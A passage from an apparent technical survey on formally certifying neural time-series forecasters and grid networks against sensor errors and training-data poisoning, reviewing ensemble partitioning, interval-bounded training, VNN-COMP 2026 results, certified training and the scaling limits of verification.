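| Temperature | 3,001 | 86.7 | 25.7 (1,200 changes) |

A single model trained on all the data, with no guarantee, met the same limits for 71.3% of house prices and 85.9% of temperatures. Splitting the data therefore reduced accuracy considerably for house prices but very little for temperatures. With 701 models, each house-price model was trained on about 17 records, while even the smallest temperature models were trained on about 100 and were linear.

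Hammoudeh and Lowd also relaxed the assumption that one change can move a model's forecast anywhere. They retrained each model repeatedly, leaving out a different record each time. If no single deletion pushes the model's forecast past the limit, the attacker must delete at least two records from that model's block. If this holds for every model in the 101-model example, the forecast is guaranteed to stay within the 5 MW tolerance after 51 deletions instead of 25. On the temperature data, they used 51 models to certify 76.8% of predictions against 50 deletions, twice the number of deletions the basic rule can cover with that many models. This stronger guarantee doesn't extend to added or altered records.

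### Cutting up a time series

Hammoudeh and Lowd assigned records to blocks at random. If a user did this with overlapping windows, the 25 examples that contain one reading could go to 25 different models, and a guarantee for 50 corrupted models would cover only two altered readings. To avoid this, the user has to divide the readings into blocks before building the windows inside each block.

The block boundaries should be fixed dates. If the user cuts a new block after every 434 readings, deleting one reading near the start shifts the boundaries that follow and changes every later block.

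Splitting five years of hourly data among 101 models gives each about 434 readings, or 18 days. The split loses the examples that straddle a boundary, which are only about 5% of the total with a 24-hour window but 39% with a one-week window. The larger problem is that a model trained on 18 days in January has no data from summer or from a full year. Models trained on different seasons will also produce different forecasts, which spreads out the ordered forecasts and weakens the certificate.

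Building each block from two or three separate weeks in different seasons would reduce the disagreement, but no model's training data would contain a pattern longer than a week. A meter that fails for 30 days would also corrupt five or six models instead of two or three.

Any step that uses the whole history undoes the separation. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoided standardizing features by the mean and variance of the full dataset, because one altered record would then affect every model. A seasonal adjustment estimated from all five years would cause the same problem.

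### Bounding every model that training could produce

Sosnin and colleagues keep a single model and its ordinary training procedure. Gradient training starts from fixed parameters and adjusts them after each batch of examples. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps an interval [θ_L, θ_U] for every parameter and updates it in three steps:

1. For each example in the batch, it bounds the gradient over all parameters in the current intervals, once with the clean example and once with the worst allowed alteration.
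2. It adds up the clean bounds, adds the n largest increases that alterations could cause, and divides by the batch size. This gives an upper limit Δ_U on the average gradient, and a similar calculation gives the lower limit Δ_L.
3. With learning rate α, it replaces θ_L by θ_L − αΔ_U and θ_U by θ_U − αΔ_L.

The final intervals contain every model that training could produce under the attack. A verifier then bounds the forecast over all these models, using bound propagation with intervals for the weights. If the set of allowed perturbations is unbounded, training must also clip each example's gradient, since an arbitrary record could otherwise have an unlimited effect.

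A forecaster with one parameter shows how the intervals behave. It predicts the next load as θ times the latest load. In every clean example both loads are 100 MW, so θ should be 1. Each batch has ten examples, and the attacker can change one target per batch by up to 50 MW. The learning rate is set so that each step moves θ halfway to the value that best fits the batch. The altered target can shift that value by up to 0.05, and therefore θ by up to 0.025 in one step.

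Each step also halves the effect of earlier poisoning, so if w is the largest error in θ before a step, the largest error after it is 0.5w + 0.025. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the old θ and its gradient as independent, and it gives 1.5w + 0.025 instead. For a load of 100 MW, the forecast can move as follows.

| Training steps | Largest true movement (MW) | Interval limit (MW) |
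|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 4.84 | 33 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 283 |

The same growth appeared when a forecaster fed its predictions back as inputs, but there it happened over hours instead of training steps. With 100 examples per batch and still only one altered target, every figure would be ten times smaller. Sosnin and colleagues likewise report that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

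### A test on household electricity

In one of the experiments, a network predicted energy use. It had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 651 parameters, and trained on 2,049,280 records of household electricity consumption in a single pass, in batches of 10,000. Training took 0.25 seconds per batch with bounds and 0.12 seconds without them.

The poisoning budget applies to each batch. In one series of tests, the attacker could alter 100 records per batch, or 1% of the data, and change each input by up to 0.01. The paper plots the limits on the model's mean squared error but does not list their values. The limits loosened with a larger budget, a wider or deeper network, or a higher learning rate, and tightened with larger batches. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), a later extension of the work, reports that the limits were still informative in the most extreme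 test, where the attacker could alter all 10,000 records in every batch.

The guarantee applies to a regression table, not to a forecaster trained on windows of past readings. Each record has 11 features, too few to hold 24 past readings. If the records were overlapping 24-hour windows in time order, a budget of 100 altered records per batch would cover any four altered readings. If each of the 205 batches instead took every 205th window, no batch would contain the same reading twice, and the same budget would cover any 100 altered readings.

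The interval method is faster, but splitting the training data can give stronger guarantees. On handwritten digits with altered labels, an ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours to certify, while the interval method took seconds. The ensemble gave the stronger certificate at every level of poisoning tested.

For larger networks, Sosnin and colleagues limited training to the last layers. They took a network that predicts steering angles from camera images, assumed its original training data were clean, and retrained its final layers on possibly poisoned data from another video. An engineer adapting a pretrained forecaster to local data could also retrain only the last layers, which would leave fewer parameters to bound. The certificate would not cover poisoning in the original training data.

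### Exact bounds on training

The 2025 extension measures how much precision the intervals lose. On a classifier with ten parameters and 128 training records, one of which could have the wrong label, the interval method took 2.2 seconds and produced widths that added up to 339.7. A mixed-integer program that encoded the whole training run reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) add the final predictions to the same program. The solver then finds either the worst possible attack or a proof that no attack succeeds, which they describe as the first sound and complete method for certifying models against poisoning. They tested it only on linear models with at most 320 training records. In the one regression task, predicting the progression of diabetes, the attacker could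 change 50 targets, and the worst attack made the training error oscillate instead of settling. On a small classification task, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only when fewer than six labels were altered. Faster bounding methods certified nothing on any of these datasets.

These certificates assume fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of examples, so they hold for one random seed. They also assume that each altered example keeps its place in its batch. Deleting a reading would break this assumption if it moved all later windows up by one place.

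If a forecaster keeps learning from new readings, an attacker can watch it and adapt. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) provides certified bounds on the damage such an attacker can do to a broad class of learning algorithms.

### Readings that corrupt both the training and the window

If a utility retrains its model every night, a false reading from yesterday can be in both the training data and today's input window. Splitting the training history no longer isolates the false reading, because all 101 models use the same input window.

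Bounds on the individual models can close this gap. Suppose a verifier computes lower and upper limits on each clean model's forecast over all allowed errors in the window. By the same counting argument as before, with r corrupted blocks the median lies between the (51 − r)th smallest lower limit and the (51 + r)th smallest upper limit. If window errors can move each model's forecast in the earlier example by up to 4.8 MW, ten corrupted blocks and a corrupted window together can move the median by at most 6.8 MW.

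No known certificate covers a forecaster trained on overlapping windows. *TimeGuard* (2026) defends forecasters against planted triggers by training them on samples it selects as reliable, but the evidence for this defense is experimental. In tests on traffic, weather and transformer data, it selected fewer poisoned samples than a version that relied on training error alone.

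## Which forecasting models have been verified, and what was found?

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on classifiers. In 2023, Pal and colleagues applied one of them, star sets, to networks that estimate a battery's charge and a jet engine's remaining life.

### Two scores

The study checks 100 consecutive windows for each network. For every window, the verifier computes a range that contains all possible outputs, and two scores compare these ranges with a permitted band:

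- Percentage sample robustness is the share of windows whose whole range lies inside the band.
- Percentage overlap robustness is the share of each range that lies inside the band, averaged over the windows.

In the earlier example, the load forecaster's forecast could range from 107.4 to 117.0 MW, while the band around the actual load ran from 110 to 120 MW. The first score counts this window as a failure because part of the forecast range falls below 110 MW. The second gives it 73%, because 7.0 MW of the 9.6 MW range lies inside the band.

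If the three meter errors are uniformly random, a noisy forecast has about an 85% chance of staying inside the band, so the 73% overlap score is not that probability. The score also depends on the verifier. The cruder method that bounded the movement by 9 MW gives a range from 103.2 to 121.2 MW, which lowers the same forecaster's score to 56%. Overlap is mainly a rough indication of how close a failed proof came to succeeding, whereas sample robustness counts the proofs that succeeded.

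The paper's example has five windows with overlaps of 2/2, 3/4, 3/5, 4/6 and 4/4, which average 80.33%. Only the first and last ranges lie entirely inside the band, so the sample robustness is 40%, although the paper gives it as 60%.

### Battery charge

The battery data come from tests of a single lithium-ion cell. The network's five features are voltage, current, temperature, and the averages of voltage and current. It estimates the charge at the last step of its 30-step window, so it doesn't predict future charge. Pal and colleagues trained it on one driving cycle at 25°C and tested it at −10°C. The band was 5% either side of the true charge.

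| Noise, as a share of the feature's mean | One feature: windows proved | All five features: windows proved | All five features: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 0% | 73.87% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 35.95% |

At 1% noise, all 100 windows pass. The computed range includes the estimate made without noise, so the network was also accurate to within 5% in every window, despite the cold.

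The overlap figures suggest a gradual change behind the drop from 100% to 0%. If the band lies wholly inside the computed range, an overlap of 73.87% means that the range is 1.35 times as wide as the band, and 35.95% means 2.8 times. Doubling the noise therefore roughly doubled the range. At that rate, a range centred on the band would become wider than it at a noise level a little under 2%. All the windows fail together because their ranges have similar widths. The paper reports no counterexamples, so loose bounds may explain some of the failures.

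Noise in the third feature alone never caused a failure, even at 10%, the highest level tested. But the researchers picked that feature at random. If the features are in the order the paper lists them, it is temperature. The failures at 2.5% must come mainly from the other four features, which the researchers did not test one at a time.

The scores in the table are the same whether the noise affects only the last step or all 30. Pal and colleagues suggest that noise in the last step has the largest effect. Since the overlaps match to two decimal places, the earlier readings may hardly matter, although the two averaged features include some history. At 2.5% noise in all features, verifying a window took 0.8 seconds for the last step and 59 seconds for all 30 steps. For noise in one feature, Pal and colleagues write that verifying all 30 steps took "almost three times longer", but the run times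 in their results table differ by a factor of about 30.

### Engine life

The engine data come from a widely used simulation of turbofan engine wear, and the researchers tested the network on one engine. The band extended from 10 below the true remaining life to 10 above it. Each table cell gives the percentage of windows proved, then the overlap.

| Noise level in the results table | One feature, last step | One feature, all steps | All features, last step |
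|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 / 13 | 13 / 13.31 | 13 / 13 |
| 2.5% | 13 / 13 | 12 / 13.13 | 13 / 13 |
| 5% | 13 / 13 | 8 / 12.64 | 13 / 13 |

The overlap scores suggest that the 13% pass rate reflects inaccurate estimates rather than sensitivity to noise. When the pass rate and overlap score are both 13, the 13 windows that pass account for all of the overlap, so in the other 87 no part of the computed range lies inside the band. That range always includes the clean estimate, so the network was wrong by more than 10 in those 87 windows even without added noise. The paper reports that the network follows the true remaining life poorly.

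When noise was confined to the last step, the proof succeeded at every noise level in all 13 windows where the clean estimate was good enough, so the score for this type of noise measures accuracy. Noise in one feature at every step cut the number of proofs to eight at the highest level. A band centred on the clean estimate would have shown how steady the network was in the other 87 windows.

The noise levels are uncertain because the text gives them as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the mean, while the results table and a plot in the appendix use 1%, 2.5% and 5%. Normalization also sets the training means of the network's input features to zero, so if the noise is a percentage of the normalized mean, it could be tiny whichever set of percentages is correct.

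Verifying a window took about one second for a single altered value, about 10 seconds for all 17 features at the last step, and 33 to 108 seconds for one feature at all 30 steps. The study left out noise in all features at all steps at once because verifying it would have taken too much computation.

Pal and colleagues also report that the engine network is monotonic, which they define as meaning that a small increase in a reading must not raise the estimated life. To check this, however, they fit a straight line to the bounds on the estimated life at successive times and find that it slopes down. This doesn't test how the estimate responds to a change in a reading at one moment, as the definition requires. It also doesn't prove that every estimate is lower than the one before.

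The networks accept windows of any length because their convolutional layers pad the series to keep its length and their other layers act on each time step separately. Pal (2024), in *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, later extended the same verification tool to LSTM layers and applied this kind of analysis to audio classifiers and to autoencoders, which compress a series and then reconstruct it.

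### The Collins Aerospace benchmark

Collins Aerospace's remaining-life benchmark contains more varied verification questions. It uses three convolutional ReLU networks that differ in number of filters and input size. Collins trained all three on the same records of a mechanical component wearing out during flight. The networks estimate how much life the component has left, which an airline could use to schedule repairs and pilots could use to monitor its condition in flight.

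The benchmark has three kinds of property:

- Robustness properties alter between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity properties shift inputs in one direction, by 5% to 20%.
- If-then properties vary in difficulty, depending on the width of their ranges.

The first two are local. A script builds the properties around windows picked at random from the test data, and the windows change with the random seed. Individual changes can be much larger than the battery study's maximum of 10%, but they affect at most 16 values, compared with up to 150 in the battery study.

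Monotonicity does not require choosing a tolerance, which is a difficulty with the robustness properties. Any rise in the estimate when the component looks more worn is wrong, however small. But a network that ignores its inputs also passes, so monotonicity is useful only alongside an accuracy check.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describe the same three types of property. The 2026 entry still links to the files from 2022, so the benchmark doesn't reflect changes in forecasting models since then. The contest allows at most six hours for each benchmark, or an average of at most 5.8 minutes for each of the 62 problems in 2026.

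Scores on this benchmark measure how well verifiers can prove or disprove properties in a few minutes, not how robust the estimators are. A counterexample earns as many points as a proof, so a tool could score full marks on a network that fails every property.

In April 2023, EASA and Collins published *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), the report on the joint project described earlier. Pal and colleagues refer readers to it for details of monotonicity and contrast its fixed-size windows with their own.

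### Networks that act on the load

Researchers have verified larger networks for power grids, but these take the load as an input and predict how to run the grid instead of forecasting load. Giraud and colleagues verified networks with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units, for grids with 57 to 793 connection points. They let each load vary from 60% to 100% of its nominal value, so the perturbation set covered a whole operating range, as in Venzke and colleagues' tests.

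The study compared a "power" network, which predicts the generator settings directly, with a "voltage" network, which predicts the voltage at every point. For the voltage network, the verifier must work out currents and generator output from the predicted voltages, using products of uncertain quantities. Each design had one version trained normally and another trained with an added penalty equal to CROWN's upper limit on the worst violation of the grid's constraints.

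The table shows how far generator output could exceed its limits with the voltage networks. The true worst case lies between the largest violation found in 5,000 test cases and the proved figure. If one unit is 100 MW, as is usual for these test grids, the largest grid's total nominal load is about 132 units.

| Connection points | Normal training: worst test case | Normal training: proved limit | Trained with penalty: worst test case | Trained with penalty: proved limit |
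|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The limit of 3,820 units is valid but useless because it is about 29 times the whole grid's load. Giraud and colleagues blame loose bounds and short time limits of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the others. The penalty hardly changed the worst test cases, though on the smallest grid the worst case tripled. It mainly made the networks easier to bound. On the 118-point grid, the true worst case for the penalized network lies between 1.48 and 2.32 units, a range narrow enough to be informative.

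The paper verifies all operating constraints of these networks in the sense that it computes an upper limit on how far each can be violated. That limit is often above zero, but the method did prove that some constraints always hold. With the penalty, the 57-point voltage network never overloads a line, and the 118-point power network always keeps generator voltages within their allowed range.

The penalty increased the training time of the largest voltage network from 20 hours to 28. It also reduced the network's average match to the real power demanded at each point from 89.5% to 84.9%, although total generation still matched total demand to within about 1.3%.

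A utility could combine such a proof with one about its load forecaster. If a certificate proves that every predicted load stays within 5 MW of its clean value, the utility could verify the second network over just those loads, which would bound the effect of bad meter readings on the generators. For the power networks, narrowing the range of loads reduced nearly all the proved violations almost to zero. For the voltage networks, the proved limits stayed large even on very small ranges, so a tight certificate for the forecaster might not help much.

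Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that choose which power lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire (*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*). Finding the best choice by conventional optimization takes more than 15 hours on a grid with 118 connection points. The researchers let loads vary by up to 25% in either direction and searched for the inputs that would force the operator to cut off the most demand, even after adjusting the generators optimally.

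Chevalier and colleagues tested 12 networks with up to 9.64 million parameters, and each search took between about one and 31 seconds. The searches found cuts 1.15 to 3.6 times as large as the worst among 100 random inputs. Although the paper's title includes the word "verification", the method gives only a lower limit on the worst case, so it can show that a network is unsafe but cannot prove that one is safe. A safety proof would need an upper limit, which they leave to future work.

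### What does GeoCert certify?

*GeoCert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster that issues a certificate with each prediction. The forecaster represents each series as a point in hyperbolic space, which has negative curvature, and moves the point along a path to produce the forecast. The paper tests it on electricity, exchange rate, weather, solar power and road traffic data, using windows of 96 past values.

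A forecast is certified if it violates its constraints, such as physical laws, by less than a small amount ε. The robustness property defined at the start instead compares forecasts from clean and altered data. If a load forecast must lie between 0 and 200 MW, for example, a false reading could move it from 112 to 180 MW without affecting the certificate, because both values are within the limits.

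The paper's theorems also concern other quantities. One limits how far forecasts can stray from the set that satisfies the constraints, and another limits the computation needed to check them. The main inequality bounds the average squared error:

E‖X̂ − X‖² ≤ ε_approx² + (L·ε)² + O(1/(|K|T)).

Here X̂ is the forecast, X is the true value, ε_approx is the model's approximation error, L is a constant, and K is the curvature. The paper also uses T for the forecast length. The inequality has no term for the size of an input error, so it can't be used to calculate the effect of a 2 MW meter error. It also bounds an average, so errors on particular inputs can still be large.

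Negative curvature alone doesn't guarantee that nearby paths draw together and disturbances shrink, contrary to the theorem closest to robustness. In hyperbolic space, two straight paths that leave the same point in different directions move apart exponentially, while paths heading for the same infinitely distant point draw together. Whether disturbances shrink therefore depends on which paths the forecaster follows. Even if those paths converge, a certificate for raw readings must also cover the steps before and after them. For example, if the first layers multiply an error by ten, the path halves it, and the last layers leave it unchanged, the forecast moves by five times the original error.

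Tests with random noise cannot fill this gap, because they can miss the worst case.

The reported certification rates are also inconsistent. The text gives a rate of at least 0.92, but the averages in the results table are 0.503 for exchange rates, 0.691 for weather and 0.593 for solar power. Elsewhere, the paper reports that every test sequence satisfied the constraints.

Zhang and colleagues also report that GeoCert is more accurate than α-CROWN and trains about ten times faster. But α-CROWN is a verifier and has no forecasting accuracy or training time of its own, so the figures given for it must belong to a network it was paired with. The certification speeds aren't directly comparable either, because GeoCert takes 0.205 milliseconds to certify one forecast against its constraints, while α-CROWN bounds every forecast that a set of altered inputs could produce.

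## How large a model can be verified?

The remaining-life networks in the Collins benchmark have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, and at the 2026 verification competition seven tools settled all 62 problems about them. Many newer forecasting models have hundreds of millions of parameters or more. But difficulty depends much less on parameter count than on how many inputs can change and what the network does with them. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which came third and fourth, each proved 15 properties of a network with 138 million parameters but none of a network with only 275 parameters.

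### The 2026 competition

The competition ran 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. Six more benchmarks, which fewer than half of the participants had voted for, formed a separate track. According to Ladner and colleagues, each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost, two of which had a graphics processor. Two benchmarks had total time limits above the usual six hours. Tools get no extra points for finishing early. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

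α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points on the regular benchmarks. Vibecheck scored 2,279, PyRAT 1,814 and NeuralSAT 1,726, well ahead of NNV in fifth place with 1,150. α,β-CROWN also came first in the previous year's contest, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes. Vibecheck is newer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code, and it combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound.

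α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the regular problems, while SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, settled 46%. Neither figure estimates the share of real models that a verifier can handle. Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on them, and they aim for problems that are hard but not hopeless. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and removed from several of them the properties that plain CROWN can prove.

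### Large networks with few changing inputs

The table shows how little the parameter count has to do with the results. "Settled" means either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
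| Remaining-life estimators | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

The lattice networks take minima and maxima of linear functions of two inputs. Each input has a wide range, from −2 to 2, but with only two inputs a verifier can cut the square of possible inputs into small pieces and bound the output on each. Halving both ranges ten times gives about a million pieces. With a window of 96 readings, halving each range once gives about 8 × 10²⁸ pieces. The lattice networks also compute less than their parameter counts would imply, because the conversion to a standard layout fills their weight matrices with zeros.

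α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, an image classifier. These properties range from a change in one pixel value to changes in all 150,528. A change in one pixel reaches only a small patch of each early convolutional layer, so most neurons there keep a fixed value and need no relaxation. When every pixel can change, a proof for a model this large probably depends on the changes being small enough to leave most neurons stable.

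The drone controller is tiny, but its properties are hard to verify because they cover a large region of states instead of a small neighbourhood of one input. The task is to prove that the controller is stable throughout a ring-shaped region around its target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved the 68 true properties and refuted the other 12, while no other tool proved any of the 68. A forecaster's if-then properties can also be hard to verify because their input ranges may be much wider than a meter's measurement error.

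Transformers did worst among the networks in the table. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, made its vision transformers easier to verify by cutting them to two or three layers and replacing their usual normalization. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range, and each problem had a 100-second limit. The 123 proofs cover 62% of the problems, but the team had already removed the images that simpler methods could verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but the benchmark is a weak check on that claim because the team had also removed the images for which it found counterexamples.

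Attention layers are easier to verify when fewer inputs vary. Some of the image generators contain a vision transformer and have only five inputs. Verifying a transformer forecaster against one altered reading may therefore be feasible long before verifying it against errors in the whole window.

### What makes a proof expensive?

More uncertain inputs, or wider ranges for the same inputs, usually make more neurons unstable. Relusplitter, a method for generating hard test problems, isolates the effect of these neurons. Given a network and a property, it produces a second network that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons.

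A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's output h always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on, so a verifier needs no relaxation. But h can also be written as

h = 2 + relu(h − 2) − relu(2 − h).

Both ReLUs are now unstable. CROWN's usual slopes bound this expression between 0 and 4, although its value still lies between 1 and 3. Better slopes recover the exact range here, but in a large network the verifier has many slopes to choose and may also have to split neurons. On the Relusplitter benchmark, which mixes original and altered networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 problems, while PyRAT settled 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

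This is also why adding weights doesn't necessarily make a network much harder to verify. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, but at most 1,000 unstable ReLUs.

Depth makes verification harder because each relaxed layer starts from the loose bounds of the layer before it, as does each time step in a recurrent forecaster. Attention and LSTM gates add difficulty because they multiply uncertain quantities. Networks that round internal values to +1 or −1 are also hard to verify. The competition included 45 properties of such networks, which classify traffic signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, but no tool proved any.

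Forecasters with more outputs take more computation to verify. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, predicts nine quantiles for every future step. Setting an upper and a lower limit on each quantile of a 24-hour forecast therefore requires 24 × 9 × 2 = 432 limits, compared with 48 for a single predicted value per hour. The verifier can reuse the same bounds on the hidden neurons for every limit, but it may have to optimize slopes or split cases separately for each one.

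### Certified training

Developers can make a model easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in its training. This is certified training. For a forecaster with target y, one version minimizes

(1 − κ)·(f(x_adv) − y)² + κ·max((L − y)², (U − y)²).

Here x_adv is the worst input that a simulated attack finds, L and U are the limits from interval arithmetic, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term measures the error that this attack causes, and the second is an upper limit on the error that any allowed change could cause.

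The two-input network from the section on bounds has forecasts between 1 and 3, but intervals give a range of 0 to 3. If the target is 2, the worst attack causes a squared error of 1, while the interval bound on that error is 4. Training can reduce the second term by making the forecast steadier or by finding weights that give tighter intervals. Giraud and colleagues' penalty for power-grid networks worked mainly by tightening the intervals.

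Certified training doesn't always make verification fast. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that, like the formula above, combines an attack with interval bounds. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the results below, "certified" means the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label.

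| Images | Allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timed out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Normal | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Normal | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Normal | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

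Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these alone used about 832 hours of computing, or 35 days on one machine.

The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. The wide network has lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many undecided images. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3%, if none of those images are robust, to 74.6%, if all of them are. The range for the normal network is 66.0% to 72.6%. A comparison of certified scores can therefore rank a model that is easier to verify above one that is more robust.

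On CIFAR-10, the networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 timed out about 1.3% of the time, far less than those trained for 2/255. They were also less accurate on clean images, at about 57% compared with 84%. Training for larger changes probably pushed the networks towards simpler functions, which are easier to bound. A forecaster trained for large sensor errors might likewise be easy to verify but too inaccurate to use.

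### Simplifying the model

Another approach is to verify a simpler model. Engineers can shorten the input window, which removes inputs and, in a recurrent model, time steps. Pruning removes weights or neurons. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Engineers can also replace operations that verifiers handle badly. For example, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the normalization in its vision transformers with batch normalization, which is linear after training because it uses fixed numbers.

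Other benchmarks rely on similar changes. The competition's object detector is based on YOLOv2 but has a much smaller core. Another benchmark began with a database index in which one network chooses which of several others to run. Most verifiers can't handle switching between networks, so the benchmark uses a single larger network instead. Results for these replacements don't automatically apply to the original systems.

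A proof about a simplified model g carries over to the original f only if someone bounds the difference between them on the whole perturbation set. Suppose a verifier has proved that |g(x') − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x' in P(x). Suppose also that |f(x') − g(x')| ≤ η for every x' in P(x). Then

|f(x') − f(x)| ≤ |f(x') − g(x')| + |g(x') − g(x)| + |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε + 2η.

The last of the three differences involves only the clean input, so an engineer can calculate it by running both models once. If it equals d, the limit improves to ε + η + d.

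The load forecaster gives a simple example. Its oldest reading has a coefficient of only 0.2, so an engineer might replace that reading with the constant 100 MW. The simplified forecast is

1.5x(t) − 0.7x(t−1) + 20.

Meter errors of up to 2 MW can move the simplified model's forecast by at most 2 × (1.5 + 0.7) = 4.4 MW. The two models' forecasts differ by 0.2 times the error in the oldest reading, so by at most 0.4 MW, and they are identical on the clean window of 100, 104 and 110 MW. The original model's forecast can therefore move by at most 4.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 4.8 MW, which is its true worst case. Without the comparison on the clean window, the limit would be 5.2 MW.

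A small average difference between a distilled forecaster and the original doesn't guarantee a small difference on every input. The two might match to within 0.1 MW on 10,000 past windows and still differ by much more on the worst-case zigzag perturbation.

Proving a value for η means bounding f − g, which again involves the large model f. The work saved by the simplification depends on what the models share. If an engineer prunes a single neuron from the last hidden layer, everything before that layer is identical and cancels. If the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.3 on the perturbation set and the forecast multiplies it by 2, removing it changes the forecast by at most 0.6. Removing a neuron that is off throughout the set doesn't change the forecast there, although the neuron may be needed for other windows. A distilled network usually shares no layers with the original, so the verifier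 still has to bound the large model, and using the small one saves little work.

The difficulty disappears if the engineer deploys the simplified model. This may reduce accuracy, but sometimes by very little. Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods, including automatic ARIMA, which selects a linear formula based on past values and past errors. On artificial seasonal data with at least four cycles, generated by an ARIMA-type model, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. On 101 real economic series from after the period covered by TimesFM-3's documented training data, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods.

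An ARIMA forecast with fixed coefficients is linear in the past data, so the dual-norm rule gives its exact worst case. Automatic ARIMA chooses its formula and coefficients from the data it receives, so a proof would also have to cover that choice. Using a classical method also risks larger errors. In the main simulations, every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times that of the best method in some setting, while TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times the best.

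### Time-series foundation models

TimesFM-3 has 330,710,976 parameters, about 2.4 times as many as VGG-16. The vision transformers are a better comparison. They have two or three transformer layers, while TimesFM-3 has 20. TimesFM-3 also has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

Other forecasters are larger still. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) present five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. They also list Timer-S1, which has 8.3 billion parameters but uses only 750 million at a time, and Xihe-ultra, which they estimate at about 3 billion. Evidence about the robustness of such models comes mainly from attacks, such as those Zhang and colleagues tested on six earlier models.

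Longer input windows also make verification harder. TimesFM-3 groups its readings into patches of 32 and represents each patch with 1,280 numbers. A window of 512 readings gives 16 patches, or 20,480 values per layer. The longest window it accepts, 15,360 readings, gives 614,400. Linear relaxation needs a backward pass for each value it bounds. The longest window needs 30 times as many passes as the 512-reading window, and each pass is at least 30 times as long, so the total computation is at least 900 times as large.

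Each forecast step in TimesFM-3 comes from a single pass through the network, and the same is true of Toto 2.0 except on very long horizons. A verifier therefore avoids the rapid growth in bounds that occurs when a model feeds its forecasts back as inputs. A researcher could start with the 4-million-parameter version of Toto 2.0, but even that has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer in the competition.

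The steps before and after the transformer layers would make verification harder. TimesFM-3 normalizes each series and removes a linear trend if the trend is strong, so a small error in the data could switch that correction on or off. Toto 2.0 compresses large values roughly logarithmically and reverses the compression at the end. A verified range of 0 to 1 for the compressed forecast becomes 0 to 1.2 in scaled units after the reversal, while a range of 2 to 3 becomes 3.6 to 10.0. Equally loose bounds inside the network therefore produce much wider final ranges when the forecast values are unusually high or low.

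### Forecasts from text

A language model can forecast from a prompt that lists past readings and describes conditions such as the weather or a coming holiday. The perturbation set for such a prompt is hard to write in a form that a verifier can use. A meter error of up to 2 MW is an interval of numbers, but the model receives text. The strings "99.9" and "100.0" share no digits and differ in length, although the readings are only 0.1 MW apart.

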